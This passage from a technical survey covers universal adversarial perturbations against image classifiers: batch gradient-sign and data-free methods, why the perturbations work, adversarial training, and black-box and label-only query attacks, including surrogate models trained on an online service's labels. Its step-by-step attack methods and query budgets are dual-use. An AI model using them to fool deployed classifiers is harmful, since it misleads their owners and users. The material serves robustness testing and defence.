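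Shuffling the sample images gave a different perturbation each time, and for GoogLeNet the normalised inner product of any two was at most 0.1. This value is 1 for two perturbations in the same direction and 0 for two at right angles. In the 2016 paper, perturbations computed on one network also fooled others, though usually less often.

### Gradient-sign steps on a batch

The image-by-image algorithm is slow, because it runs DeepFool separately for every image that it has not yet fooled. Shafahi and colleagues instead look for the v that maximises the average loss over all the sample images. Their method takes BIM's step on a batch of images at once:

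vₖ₊₁ = Clip( vₖ + α · sign( average of ∇J(x + vₖ, y) over the batch ) )

The program adds the same perturbation vₖ to every image in the batch, averages their input gradients, and takes the sign of the average. Clip keeps each value of v between −ε and ε. The next step uses another batch.

An average loss can be misleading because the usual loss has no upper limit, so a perturbation could raise the average by making the classifier extremely wrong on one image without affecting the others. Shafahi and colleagues therefore cap each image's loss at a value β. An image above the cap has a gradient of zero and no longer affects the step, much as the older algorithm skips images it has already fooled. On Inception v3, the attack did better with β = 9 than with no cap. A loss of 9 means the correct label has a probability of about 0.012%.

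The starting point can matter here too. On the six-input classifier with a logistic loss, the gradients of the positive and negative inputs cancel at v = 0, so the method never moves from there. From a random start, one group's gradients outweigh the other's, and the shift grows until it fools the classifier on three inputs.

Shafahi and colleagues compared the two algorithms on the same 5,000 ImageNet images, with ten passes each, ε = 10 and a step size of 1. Inception v1 is another name for GoogLeNet.

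| | Inception v1 | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on clean validation images | 69.7% | 70.9% |
| Accuracy after image-by-image algorithm | 40.7% | 36.0% |
| Accuracy after gradient-sign method | 19.8% | 22.5% |
| Time, image-by-image algorithm | 9,856 s | 6,076 s |
| Time, gradient-sign method | 482 s | 953 s |

The gradient-sign method was about 20 times faster on one network and 6 times faster on the other, and its attack was more effective on both. The older algorithm might have matched it with more passes, but would have taken even longer. In a separate test on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8, plain gradient steps lowered a network's accuracy from 95.2% to 42.56%, while gradient-sign steps lowered it to 13.79%. Adding momentum to the plain steps worked about as well as taking signs.

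Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) write in *Improving Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation via Dynamic Maximin Optimization* that gradient steps on batches have since become the common way to compute UAPs. They use the label the classifier assigns to the clean image as y, so the tester doesn't need to know the correct labels.

Their own method makes the task harder during the computation. For each batch, it slightly adjusts a copy of the network's parameters to lower the loss, then slightly adjusts the images to lower it further. It updates the perturbation against this altered network and these altered images, then returns to the originals for the next batch. The permitted alterations grow over the run. This is meant to make the perturbation depend less on the details of one network or one set of images.

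With 10,000 sample images and a perturbation limit of 10, the method reached an average fooling rate of 95.92% on five older networks. The 2016 algorithm averaged 82.46% on the same networks. The best previous method averaged 94.98%, which left little room for improvement. With only 500 images, the gain over the previous best was larger, at about 12 percentage points on average.

### Why one perturbation can work on most images

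A linear classifier with two equally common labels can't have a fooling rate above 50%, but ImageNet networks can have rates above 90%, partly because they have 1,000 labels. In a linear classifier with many labels, v changes each label's score by a fixed amount, whatever the image. Images that already have the label whose score rises the most keep it, but v may switch all the others to it. With 1,000 equally common labels, the maximum fooling rate is therefore 99.9% instead of 50%.

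The UAPs of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues seem to work in a similar way. For each of GoogLeNet's labels, they recorded which wrong label most of its perturbed images received, and drew an arrow from the first label to the second. The arrows formed separate groups, and most arrows in each group pointed to a single label. They suggest that these "dominant labels" occupy large regions of the space of images. The algorithm only requires the label to change, so they had not chosen the dominant labels in advance.

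Some labels are also easier to target than others. In *Simple Iterative Method for Generating Targeted Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, Hirano and Takemoto (2020) adapted the image-by-image loop to push all images towards one chosen label. In the less successful of their two settings, ResNet-50 gave the target label to 74.4% of test images when the target was a stone wall, but to only 46.6% when it was broccoli.

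The existence of dominant labels doesn't explain why such a small perturbation is enough to change how the images are classified. On CaffeNet, a universal perturbation with a Euclidean norm of 2,000 fooled 85% of validation images, while a random one of the same norm fooled only 10%. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues estimate that to fool most images, a random perturbation would need a norm of about 20,000, ten times that of the UAP, while a perturbation computed for a single image would need a norm of only about 50, a fortieth of the UAP's.

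#### Correlated boundaries

Their explanation is that the boundaries near different images face in similar directions. The smallest perturbation that changes an image's label points toward the nearest boundary at a right angle. In a linear classifier with two labels, this direction is the same for every image, apart from its sign. If the directions in a deep network were unrelated, the best universal perturbation would be about as large as a random one.

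"Universal adversarial perturbations" computed the smallest perturbation that changed CaffeNet's prediction for each of many validation images, scaled each perturbation to length 1, and put them all into a matrix. The matrix's singular values show how much of the collection lies along each of a set of perpendicular directions. They fell quickly, whereas they fall slowly for random vectors, so a small number of directions accounted for most of the perturbations.

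They then picked a random vector with a norm of 2,000 from the space spanned by the first 100 of these directions. It fooled the classifier on nearly 38% of new images, almost four times as many as an ordinary random vector. This is good evidence that the shared directions matter. It also helps explain why 500 sample images can be enough, since there are far fewer of these directions than pixels. The algorithm's rate of 85% is much higher, presumably because it chooses a good direction within this space instead of a random one.

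#### Curved boundaries

A year later, some of the same researchers found that this explanation was incomplete. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2017), in *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations*, proved a theorem for classifiers whose boundaries are flat near each image. Suppose that every image lies at distance 1 from its nearest boundary, and that the directions to these boundaries all lie in a space of m dimensions. Then some vector v with a norm of at most

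√(e·m) / δ, where e ≈ 2.718,

changes the label of all but a share δ of the images, if the attacker may choose between adding and subtracting v for each image. This choice makes the task easier. It would raise the fooling rate on the six-input classifier from 50% to 100%, for example.

For a linear classifier, m is one less than the number of labels. To fool 85% of images, the theorem guarantees a vector about 33 times as long as the distance to the boundary if there are 10 labels, and about 347 times as long if there are 1,000. The perturbation for CaffeNet was only about 40 times that distance. In deep networks m is typically larger than the number of labels, which weakens the guarantee further. Flat boundaries with correlated directions therefore can't fully explain why the observed perturbations are so small.

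Their second theorem uses curvature instead. Suppose a classifier gives the same label to everything inside a circle of radius 5, and an image lies inside the circle, 1 unit from the edge. The shortest way out is straight ahead, but a sideways move in either direction also reaches the edge after 3 units, because the edge curves around the image. If the edge were a straight line, a sideways move would never reach it. If a second image lies 1 unit from the edge on the opposite side of the circle, the shortest ways out for the two images point in opposite directions. No single short move works for both, but a sideways move of slightly more than 3 units takes both out of the circle.

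According to the theorem, small universal perturbations exist if the boundaries near most images curve in this way along the same set of directions. The more the boundaries curve, the smaller the perturbation can be. The shortest paths across the boundaries no longer need to be similar, and the attacker doesn't have to choose a sign for each image. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues report that deep networks have such shared directions, and that random vectors chosen from among them work well as universal perturbations. Their emphasis on curvature differs from that of Goodfellow and colleagues, who explained adversarial examples by how close networks are to being linear.

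#### Perturbations as features

Another explanation is that the network detects features in the UAP itself, while the image acts as noise. *A Survey On Universal Adversarial Attack* describes experiments comparing a network's outputs for an image, for a UAP, and for the two added together. The output for the sum was much closer to the output for the UAP than to the output for the image, but this did not happen with input-specific perturbations. A perturbation computed to make the network classify images as sea lions also contained patterns that people could recognise as a sea lion.

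This fits well with dominant labels and doesn't conflict with the geometric explanations, which describe the boundaries but not what the network has learned. The 2021 survey described research into the causes as being at a very early stage.

### Training against universal perturbations

One defence is to add universal perturbations to some of the network's training images. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed ten UAPs for VGG-F and trained the network for five more passes through the data, adding one of the ten to each image with a probability of one half. They scaled the perturbation for each image to the smallest size that fooled the network. A new UAP computed for the retrained network had a fooling rate of 76.2%, down from 93.7% before retraining.

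The retrained network was still very vulnerable, and its error rate on clean images had risen slightly. Repeating the procedure with ten new perturbations gave a fooling rate of 80.0%, and further rounds did not bring it below 76.2%. *A Survey On Universal Adversarial Attack* attributes the poor result to the use of fixed perturbations, since the network may learn to resist only those. This is plausible because UAPs are diverse, so an attacker can compute another one in a different direction.

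Shafahi and colleagues avoid this problem by updating the perturbation throughout training. For each batch, they first adjust the network's parameters to lower the loss on perturbed images, and then take one gradient-sign step on v to raise it again. This doubles the cost of training. A cheaper version computes both updates from the same backward pass and costs almost nothing extra. They tested both versions on AlexNet, with ε = 10 and new perturbations for each network:

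| Training | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy under universal attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 56.4% | 3.9% |
| Universal adversarial training | 49.5% | 42.0% |
| Cheaper version | 48.4% | 28.3% |

The full version helped far more than retraining on fixed perturbations seems to have done for VGG-F, though the two experiments used different networks and measures. It also lowered accuracy on clean images by about 7 points. The attacks in this test were weaker than current ones, so the 42.0% may be too high. Researchers are still proposing new training methods for this purpose, as in *Democratic Training Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2025).

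### Doing without sample images

A tester may have a network's parameters but no images like those it was trained on. A data-free method computes a UAP from the parameters alone. It can't maximise the loss on real images, so it needs a different objective and a substitute for those images.

The earliest such method, Fast Feature Fool (2017), searches for a perturbation that makes the outputs of the network's layers, called activations, as large as possible. Activations represent features the network has detected, such as edges or textures. A perturbation that produces very strong activations on its own can drown out those from a real image. With full access and a limit of 10, the method fooled VGG-19 on 43.62% of images, compared with 77.8% for the 2016 algorithm, which used real images.

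Later methods found better substitutes for the missing images. For each label, one method starts from noise and adjusts it until the network assigns that label with high confidence. Another uses artificial jigsaw patterns. A third uses photographs from an unrelated collection, and its perturbation fooled VGG-16 on 92.2% of ImageNet images. It makes sense that the choice of images matters so little if the network treats the UAP as the picture and the image it is added to as noise.

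#### The pseudo-semantic prior

Lee, Song and Son (2025), in *Data-free Universal Adversarial Perturbation with Pseudo-semantic Prior*, use the unfinished perturbation as a source of images. They noticed that a network classifies different parts of a UAP as different objects, a variety that random noise lacks. DenseNet-121 labelled one whole perturbation as a safe, but labelled pieces cut out of it as brain coral, a puck and a slot machine.

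Their method starts with a random perturbation v and repeats the following steps up to 10,000 times:

1. Add v to random noise, cut ten random regions out of the result, and enlarge each to full size. These are the stand-in images.
2. Rotate the images slightly, rescale them, or cut them into four blocks and shuffle the blocks.
3. Compare the network's output for each image with and without v. Give more weight to images whose output v hardly changes.
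4. Add v to the images and compute the size of the activations in the network's convolutional layers, which detect local patterns.
5. Change v to make these activations larger, and clip it to the limit.

The method adds up the logarithms of the activation sizes so that a layer with very large activations can't dominate the total. But the printed formula also puts each image's weight inside the logarithm, where a constant factor would only add a constant to the total and leave the gradient unchanged. Anyone reproducing the third step should therefore check the published code.

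With full access and ε = 10, the method's fooling rate averaged 89.95% across five networks, ranging from 81.43% on GoogLeNet to 96.26% on VGG-16. The best earlier data-free method averaged 87.95%. The largest improvement was on ResNet-152, from 73.15% to 85.65%.

The method depends on data slightly more than its name suggests, because Lee and colleagues chose settings such as the number of stand-in images and the range of rotations by testing on 1,000 ImageNet training images. The results changed little when they varied most of these settings, so the tuning probably didn't inflate the rates by much. Comparisons with older methods also need some care. Lee and colleagues list a fooling rate of 90.01% on VGG-16 for one of these methods, GD-UAP, while the 2021 survey and Yan and Tian both list 63.08%.

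#### Transfer to other networks

Data-free perturbations are useful in black-box tests because the tester can compute them on a public network without querying the target or using images from its domain. The table shows how well they transfer. Each row is a surrogate, and the last three columns give the average fooling rates on the other four networks. TRM-UAP is an earlier data-free method, and SGA-UAP is a strong method that uses real images.

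| Surrogate | Lee and colleagues, on the surrogate | Lee and colleagues, on the others | TRM-UAP, on the others | SGA-UAP, on the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 91.8% | 66.5% | 44.3% | 53.2% |
| VGG-16 | 96.3% | 70.5% | 63.1% | 62.0% |
| VGG-19 | 94.7% | 67.4% | 57.4% | 63.5% |
| ResNet-152 | 85.7% | 77.7% | 65.4% | 69.1% |
| GoogLeNet | 81.4% | 70.1% | 69.6% | 71.8% |

The new method's perturbations transferred better than those of SGA-UAP, which uses real images, for every surrogate except GoogLeNet. On the surrogates themselves, SGA-UAP had the higher fooling rate in all five cases, between 92.1% and 98.4%. These results are an exception to the rule of thumb, suggested by the 2021 survey, that perturbations with higher white-box rates also transfer better. A perturbation that fits one network very closely may depend on details that other networks don't share.

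The rates behind the averages vary widely between pairs of networks. A perturbation computed on VGG-19 fooled VGG-16, which has almost the same design, on 94.55% of images, but fooled AlexNet on only 48.93%.

Lee and colleagues also tested a perturbation computed on ResNet-152 against harder targets. It fooled two adversarially trained networks on only 19.8% and 13.1% of images. JPEG compression lowered its fooling rate on VGG-16 from 88.59% to 73.62%, so compression alone was a fairly weak defence.

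The method did worst on DeiT3, a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and learns how they relate. Even with full access to DeiT3, the fooling rate was only 9.54%. A perturbation computed on ConvNeXt-B, a recent convolutional network, fooled ConvNeXt-B on 86.57% of images but DeiT3 on only 13.94%. Lee and colleagues point out that they designed the method for convolutional networks. The high transfer rates in the table come from convolutional networks published between 2012 and 2015, so they are little evidence of how well the method would work on a transformer.

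#### Using only the weights

Yan and Tian work from the network's weights rather than targeting its activations. Each linear layer multiplies its input by a matrix, which stretches some directions more than others. Common nonlinear steps, such as setting negative values to zero, can't increase the distance between two inputs, so only the linear layers can amplify a small perturbation. Yan and Tian compute the direction that each linear layer stretches most, then look for a perturbation that lines up with these directions as it passes through the network.

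This worked very well on some networks, with white-box fooling rates of 94.03% on AlexNet and 93.40% on VGG-16, but less well on ResNet-152 (65.47%) and GoogLeNet (60.42%). One difficulty is that a single perturbation usually can't line up with the best direction in every layer at once. The perturbations also transferred less well than those of Lee and colleagues. From VGG-16 to ResNet-152, for example, their fooling rate was 35.67%, compared with 74.10% for Lee and colleagues' perturbations.

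The method can work with just the first layers of a network, which helps testers who have only part of it. Yan and Tian state that having access to only half of the layers lowers the fooling rate by only 4 points. Their detailed results show this for AlexNet and GoogLeNet, but the rate fell by about 14 points for VGG-19 and 26 points for VGG-16.

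## Building a universal perturbation from the target's responses

A tester who has none of the target's parameters can still look for a UAP, one fixed perturbation that changes most labels, by trying candidates on the target. The tester first sends a sample of unmodified images and records the labels the perturbation has to change. The tester then adds a candidate perturbation v to every image, sends the images again, and scores v from the responses. The difficult part is choosing the next candidate.

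### Probing in random directions

If the target returns probabilities, the tester can compute the loss for each perturbed image and use the average over the sample, L(v), as the score. The tester can't compute the gradient of L, but can measure how L changes when v changes slightly. Changing one value of v at a time would take at least 150,528 measurements for images of 224 by 224 pixels, and each measurement requires one query per sample image.

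Cheng, Dong and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Black-box Adversarial Attacks with a Transfer-based Prior*, describe a cheaper estimate that changes all the values at once, in q random directions u₁, …, u_q. For a universal perturbation it becomes

ĝ = (1/q) · Σ [ ( L(v + σuᵢ) − L(v) ) / σ ] · uᵢ,

where σ is a small probe size. If the loss rises along uᵢ, the estimate gains a multiple of uᵢ. If the loss falls, it gains a multiple of the opposite direction.

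For example, the loss L = 3v₁ + v₂ has gradient (3, 1). Starting from (0, 0) with σ = 0.1, a probe along (1, 1) raises the loss by 0.4 and contributes 4 · (1, 1) = (4, 4). A probe along (1, −1) raises it by 0.2 and contributes 2 · (1, −1) = (2, −2). Their average is (3, 1), the true gradient.

The tester then takes the same step as in the batch version of BIM, with the estimate in place of the gradient:

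v ← Clip( v + α · sign(ĝ) )

Two probes were enough in the example because the loss has only two inputs. With D inputs, a theorem by Cheng and colleagues implies that q uniformly random directions capture on average about q/(D + q − 1) of the gradient's squared length. For 20 directions and 150,528 inputs, this share is about 0.013%. The estimate still points uphill on average, but the search needs many steps.

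### Counting the queries

Suppose a tester uses 200 images and 20 random directions. At each step, the tester scores the current perturbation and 20 probes on every image, which takes 200 × 21 = 4,200 queries, so 50 steps take 210,000. Getting the labels of the unmodified images takes only 200 more. Some methods probe on both sides, at v + σu and v − σu, which would raise the number to 8,000 queries per step.

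Such a search is expensive and slow, and it is also easy to notice. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality and Robust Similarity* (2026) points out that label-only attacks often need up to tens of thousands of very similar queries. In the invented case, the target would receive 1,050 slightly different copies of each of the 200 images. If the target's owner uses a detector for such queries, the test results may depend on the detector as much as on the classifier.

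### When the target returns only labels

If the target returns only labels, the tester can still compute the share of sample images whose label has changed. But this share is a step function of v, so it stays constant until v pushes an image across a decision boundary, and then it jumps.

For example, suppose four images change labels when a perturbation in a given direction reaches sizes 1, 2, 3 and 4 respectively. The fooling rate is 25% at sizes 1.4, 1.5 and 1.6, so the finite-difference estimate at 1.5 with a step of 0.1 is zero, although a larger perturbation would fool more images. A step of 0.6 reaches size 2.1, where the second image also changes its label and the rate is 50%.

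#### Measuring distances

Hogan and Kailkhura (2018), in *Universal Decision-Based Black-Box Perturbations*, replace the fooling rate with the distance a perturbation has to go in a given direction before a chosen share of the sample images change their labels. In the example, the distance for half the images is 2. If a slightly different direction reduces it to 1.95, the tester can measure the improvement even though no label changed at the original size. The distance usually varies continuously with the direction, so random probing works again.

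To find a distance, the program tries a length, checks the labels, and repeatedly halves the interval containing the answer. Each check needs one query per image, so scoring a single direction with 200 images and ten checks would take 2,000 queries.

Hogan and Kailkhura found it difficult to minimise the distance at which every image changes its label. One of their two alternatives requires only a chosen share of the images to change label. The other finds a separate distance for each image and minimises a norm of these distances.

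They attacked a small convolutional network with 82.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and tested the perturbations on 1,000 images. The list-of-distances version achieved high fooling rates with small perturbations, but they present the rates only in a graph and give no query count, so a tester can't use the results to plan a query budget. They also report 100% success with larger perturbations, although 90% is described as optimal for ten labels in the graph's caption. The experiment is still good evidence that labels can be enough to build a universal perturbation.

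#### Using large batches

In *Decision-BADGE*, Yu, Jeon and Hwang (2023) kept the share of correct labels as the score but measured it on many images at once. With 256 images, a probe is likely to change at least a few labels. For each update, they pick a random sign for every value of the perturbation, add and subtract this pattern, and compare the accuracy on the two sets of perturbed images. The Adam optimiser then uses this result and earlier measurements to set the size of the update.

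With a maximum-norm limit of 10 on CIFAR-10, the fooling rate on ResNet-18 was 85.9%, compared with 10.5% for random noise of the same Euclidean norm. Other runs used different batch sizes but kept the number of updates at about 200,000. The query counts in the table are calculated from two candidates per update.

| Images per batch | Fooling rate on ResNet-18 | Queries |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21.0% | 0.4 million |
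| 32 | 83.4% | 12.8 million |
| 64 | 87.0% | 25.6 million |
| 256 | 87.7% | 102 million |
| 512 | 87.4% | 205 million |

A single image gives hardly any usable information, but beyond 64 images the extra queries brought almost no improvement. The best version reached 88.2% with probabilities and 87.2% with labels. Having only labels therefore lowers the result by about one point, at least for an attacker who can make tens of millions of queries. Few real interfaces would allow that many, and Yu and colleagues leave attacks with few queries to future work.

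### Fewer images and simpler patterns

The number of queries per step is proportional to the number of images, so the simplest way to reduce it is to use fewer images. In the invented case, using a new batch of 20 images at each step would reduce the total from 210,000 queries to 21,000. The score would be noisier, though, and if the target returned only labels, the score could change only in steps of 5 percentage points.

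The other way to save queries is to restrict the perturbation to a family of patterns with few parameters. If a pattern has four parameters, 20 random directions capture about 87% of the squared gradient with respect to those parameters, instead of 0.013%. But the search can then find only perturbations in that family.

#### Diagonal stripes

Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Decision-based Universal Adversarial Attack*, build the perturbation from stripes, because the first layers of convolutional networks respond strongly to them. Their method, DUAttack, is label-only and repeats the following steps:

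1. Choose a random diagonal line of pixels in one colour channel, wrapping around at the edge of the image.
2. Make two candidates, one by adding the stripe to the perturbation and one by subtracting it. Both also include a share of the earlier changes, so that successive steps don't cancel out.
3. Scale the candidates to the Euclidean limit.
4. Keep the one that changes more labels.

A 224 by 224 image has only 224 such diagonals in each of its three channels, so the search sets 672 values instead of 150,528. The printed pseudocode scales the previous perturbation in the third step instead of the new candidate, so anyone who reproduces the method should check the published code.

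The main ImageNet experiment used 500 images and 1,000 iterations. Wu and colleagues give no query count, but testing two candidates on every image in each iteration would take about a million queries. The perturbation fooled VGG-16 on 77.4% of the test images that it had classified correctly. Its Euclidean norm was 3,912, about the same as changing every pixel value by 10. A perturbation built from 32 images, with about 64,000 queries, still fooled VGG-16 on more than half of those test images.

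They also computed a perturbation for each of five networks and tested each one on the other networks. The table compares each network's own perturbation with the one for VGG-16.

| Target | Success rate, computed on the target | Success rate, computed on VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 65.1% | 68.5% |
| ResNet-50 | 40.9% | 43.1% |
| ResNet-101 | 32.8% | 38.4% |
| GoogLeNet | 34.6% | 36.7% |

On all four targets, the perturbation from VGG-16 did better than the one tuned on the target's own responses. Much of the effect must therefore come from the stripes themselves, though the responses still help to arrange them. On a handwritten-digit classifier that Wu and colleagues ran on Microsoft's Azure service, random updates succeeded 44.9% of the time, compared with 83.1% for the stripes with their update rule.

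Stripes seem to work better against some networks than others. When Yu and colleagues ran DUAttack with as many queries as their own attack, the two did about equally well on ResNet-18. On a small vision transformer, however, DUAttack had a fooling rate of 36.2%, compared with 57.7% for their attack. This difference makes sense because the stripes were chosen with convolutional networks in mind.

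#### Procedural noise

Procedural noise is texture that graphics programs generate from a formula, for example to draw clouds or marble. Co, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2018), in *Procedural Noise Adversarial Examples for Black-Box Attacks on Deep Convolutional Networks*, noticed that procedural noise looks similar to known UAPs. They mainly used Perlin noise, which interpolates smoothly between random values on a grid. Their version has four parameters: a horizontal and a vertical wavelength, the number of layers of finer detail, and the frequency of a sine function that turns the smooth texture into sharp bands.

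They first drew 1,000 Perlin patterns at random and added each to 5,000 ImageNet images, with ε = 16. Half of the patterns made Inception v3 mislabel at least 57.7% of the images, and the best reached 73.2%. These figures include the 22.3% of images that the network already got wrong. Random noise of the same maximum norm reached about 27%, less than 5 percentage points above the original error rate.

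Next, they searched for good parameters with Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the scores so far and uses it to choose the parameters with the largest expected improvement. The search needs only labels, and it converged within 100 evaluations of the sample. With 50 images, that is at most 5,000 queries, and the resulting pattern made Inception v3 mislabel 71.4% of the 5,000 test images. Using 500 images raised this to 72.9% but took up to ten times as many queries.

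The high error rates clearly come mostly from the family of patterns and only partly from the optimiser. About 2% of the random patterns had an error rate above 70.2%, so a set of 100 has an 87% chance of containing at least one such pattern, though the tester would still have to identify it from a small sample. Co and colleagues also give an example of a single pattern with error rates of 86.7% on VGG-19, 77.4% on ResNet-50 and 45.9% on an adversarially trained network.

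Procedural noise is a sensible first test because it needs few resources, but a target that resists it may still be vulnerable to other kinds of patterns. The perturbation limit of 16 is also higher than the usual 10. A follow-up, *On Procedural Adversarial Noise Attack And Defense* (2021), adds two more families, Simplex and Worley noise.

### Work from 2025 and 2026

*Towards Robust Universal Perturbation Attacks* (Wang, Khosravy and colleagues, 2026) uses a genetic algorithm, which needs no gradient estimate. The algorithm keeps a population of perturbations, combines the better ones, and changes some of their values at random. Each perturbation's score is its misclassification rate minus a penalty for exceeding a size limit that tightens during the run.

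After 64 generations, accuracy had fallen from 69.8% to 40.6% on GoogLeNet, from 76.1% to 30.9% on ResNet-50, and from 81.1% to 58.2% on the vision transformer ViT-B/16. In one illustrated run, the search mostly made an already damaging perturbation much less visible, while the misclassification rate rose only from 51.6% in the first generation to 54.7% in the last. Each generation requires one query per image for every member of the population, so a population of 50 tested on 64 images would need about 205,000 queries for 64 generations.

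Other recent work improves the gradient estimate, often using universal attacks as one of several tests. *An Enhanced Zeroth-Order Stochastic Frank-Wolfe Framework for Constrained Finite-Sum Optimization* (2025) uses the target's scores to find a universal perturbation within a Euclidean limit. In *ZOBA*, Rando and Vaiter (2026) look for UAPs with as little distortion as possible, and use the same probes to estimate several quantities to reduce the number of evaluations. They report results similar to earlier methods' in less computing time.

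Some of these test problems are easier than they sound, because the perturbation has to work on only one class. *Obtaining Lower Query Complexities through Lightweight Zeroth-Order Proximal Gradient Algorithms* (2024) uses 50 images with the same label, and *New Insight of Variance reduce in Zero-Order Hard-Thresholding* (2026) uses only 10. *A Proximal Stochastic Variance Reduced Zeroth-order Algorithm using Structured Finite-Differences* (2025) also uses one class at a time. On the six-input linear classifier discussed earlier, one shift could flip every positive input, but no shift could flip more than half of all the inputs. Success within a class is therefore weak evidence that a method can find a perturbation that works on images from several classes.

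Reusing earlier queries is another promising way to reduce the number needed. *Zeroth-Order Optimization is Secretly Single-Step Policy Optimization* (2025) reports a successful attack in about a sixth of the iterations that plain random probing needed, and *Revisiting Zeroth-Order Hessian Approximation* (2026) also finds a large reduction from reuse. Both papers tested attacks on individual images of handwritten digits, so the reduction may differ for a universal perturbation on photographs.

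### A surrogate's gradient as a first guess

Random probing starts with no idea of where the gradient points. A tester who has a surrogate can compute its gradient without any queries and use the target's responses to correct it. Cheng and colleagues do this by tilting the random directions towards the surrogate's gradient:

uᵢ = √λ · s + √(1 − λ) · rᵢ

Here, s is the surrogate's gradient scaled to length 1, and rᵢ is a random direction of length 1 at right angles to s. The probes don't use the surrogate when λ = 0, and the estimate is the surrogate's gradient when λ = 1.

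The best λ depends on c, the cosine of the angle between the surrogate's gradient and the target's. It is 0 when c² is at most 1/(D + 2q − 2), and 1 when c² is at least (2q − 1)/(D + 2q − 2). Between these thresholds, it rises with c and falls with the number of probes. For images of 299 by 299 pixels and 50 probes, the upper threshold is c ≈ 0.019, an angle of about 89 degrees, so the attack can skip the random probes for a step even when the surrogate's gradient is almost at right angles to the target's.

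The tester doesn't know c, but can estimate it from a few queries. A probe along s gives the slope of the target's loss in that direction. Dividing this slope by the length of the target's gradient gives c. Cheng and colleagues estimated the gradient's length from ten random probes and updated the estimate only every ten steps, because the length changes slowly.

They tested the method on 1,000 ImageNet images, with ResNet-152 as the surrogate and at most 10,000 queries per image. They also tried drawing the random directions as patterns of 50 by 50 pixels and enlarging them, which reduces the number of free values to 7,500. The table gives the average number of queries per successful attack. Success rates ranged from 97.7% to 100%.

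| Target | Random probes | With surrogate gradient | Coarse probes | Coarse probes with surrogate gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 1,309 | 745 | 910 | 649 |
| VGG-16 | 749 | 331 | 372 | 250 |
| ResNet-50 | 673 | 265 | 429 | 232 |

The surrogate's gradient reduced the number of queries by 43% on Inception v3 and by 61% on ResNet-50, which is closely related to the surrogate. Choosing λ anew at each step also saved queries. With λ fixed at 0.5, the attack on Inception v3 needed 1,119. The surrogate's gradient became less useful as the attack went on, so later steps needed more correction from the target's responses.

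#### What changes for a universal perturbation

Cheng and colleagues built and tested this method for single images. For a UAP, s would have to be the surrogate's average gradient over the batch, computed with the current v added to every image, and c would be the cosine between two average gradients. Averaging might cancel errors specific to single images and so make the two gradients more similar, or it might cancel much of what they have in common. The savings in the table therefore may not apply to UAPs.

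Every measurement would also require one query per image. In the invented case with 200 images and 50 steps, estimating the gradient's length every ten steps would take 10,000 queries, and the probes along s would take another 10,000. Together they would add about 10% to the original 210,000 queries. The method therefore reduces the total if the surrogate lets the tester drop more than about two of the 20 random probes per step.

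The method also needs the target's loss. If the target returns only labels, a small probe along s will often change no labels in the batch, so the estimate of c will be zero even if the surrogate is good. The tester would then need larger probes or a continuous score, such as the distance used by Hogan and Kailkhura. They also planned to add gradients from white-box models to reduce the number of queries. A simpler option is to compute a UAP on the surrogate and start the search on the target from there.

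## Training a surrogate model on the target's responses

A surrogate's gradient saves queries only if the surrogate resembles the target. A tester without a suitable public model can send images to the target, record the labels it returns, and train a new network to reproduce them. Running BIM or computing a UAP on this network takes no further queries to the target.

Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, introduced this method for an attacker who sees only labels and has no large collection of training images. The procedure has six steps:

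1. Collect a small set of images of the kind the target classifies, such as ten of each digit for a digit classifier.
2. Choose an architecture that suits the task, such as a convolutional network for images.
3. Send every image that has no label yet to the target, and record the label.
4. Train the surrogate from scratch on all the labelled images.
5. Use the surrogate's derivatives to make an altered copy of every image, and add the copies to the set.
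6. Return to step 3, and stop after a chosen number of rounds.

The altered copies are needed because a few dozen images leave most of the target's behaviour unexplored. Papernot and colleagues tried random noise instead, but the surrogates failed to learn, probably because noise looks nothing like the images the target normally receives.

The aim is to match the target's decision boundaries with few queries, and the surrogate's accuracy is secondary. For a perturbation made on the surrogate to also work on the target, the two models' labels have to change at roughly the same points in input space.

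### The Jacobian and the new images

The surrogate F takes an image x and computes a probability for each label. Its Jacobian is the table of all the derivatives of these probabilities with respect to the input values:

J(x)[j, i] = ∂Fⱼ(x) / ∂xᵢ

The Jacobian has one row for each label and one column for each input value, so for a classifier of 28 by 28 pixel digits it has 10 rows and 784 columns. Each row contains the derivatives of a single label's probability, whereas BIM uses the derivatives of the loss.

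Let O(x) be the label that the target returns for x, and let S_ρ be the set of images after ρ rounds. The next set is

S_ρ₊₁ = { x + λ · sign( J(x)[O(x)] ) : x in S_ρ } ∪ S_ρ.

For each image, the program takes the row of the surrogate's Jacobian for the label the target assigned and moves every pixel by λ in the direction of its derivative's sign. Papernot and colleagues mostly used λ = 0.1 on pixels from 0 to 1. The old images stay in the set, so the set doubles each round.

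Suppose an image has two pixels, both at 0.5, and the target labels it A. If the surrogate's probability for A rises with the first pixel and falls with the second, raising the first by 0.1 and lowering the second by 0.1 gives a new image, (0.6, 0.4). The surrogate assigns a higher probability to A for this image than for the original. If the target labels the new image B, the next round of training corrects the surrogate.

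A positive λ moves images towards higher confidence, which usually means away from the surrogate's boundary. Papernot and colleagues got better surrogates by reversing the sign of λ every few rounds. They suggest that repeated steps in one direction push pixels out of their valid range, where clipping undoes the change. Reversed steps also move images back towards the boundary, which may be part of the benefit. After nine rounds, a surrogate's labels matched those of a digit-recognition network on 89.28% of test images with the reversals and 78.01% without. The reversals did not help when the target was a decision tree.

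### Tests on three online services

Papernot and colleagues tried the procedure on MetaMind, an online service that trained classifiers on its customers' data. They uploaded 50,000 handwritten digits from MNIST, and the service trained a classifier with 94.97% accuracy. They could not see its architecture or parameters. They then trained two surrogates on the labels this classifier returned. One started from 150 MNIST test images, and the other from 100 digits they drew on a laptop trackpad. The table shows each surrogate's accuracy on MNIST test images.

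| Rounds of new images | Started from MNIST | Started from drawn digits |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24.86% | 18.70% |
| 2 | 65.38% | 29.79% |
| 4 | 80.36% | 40.64% |
| 6 | 81.20% | 67.00% |

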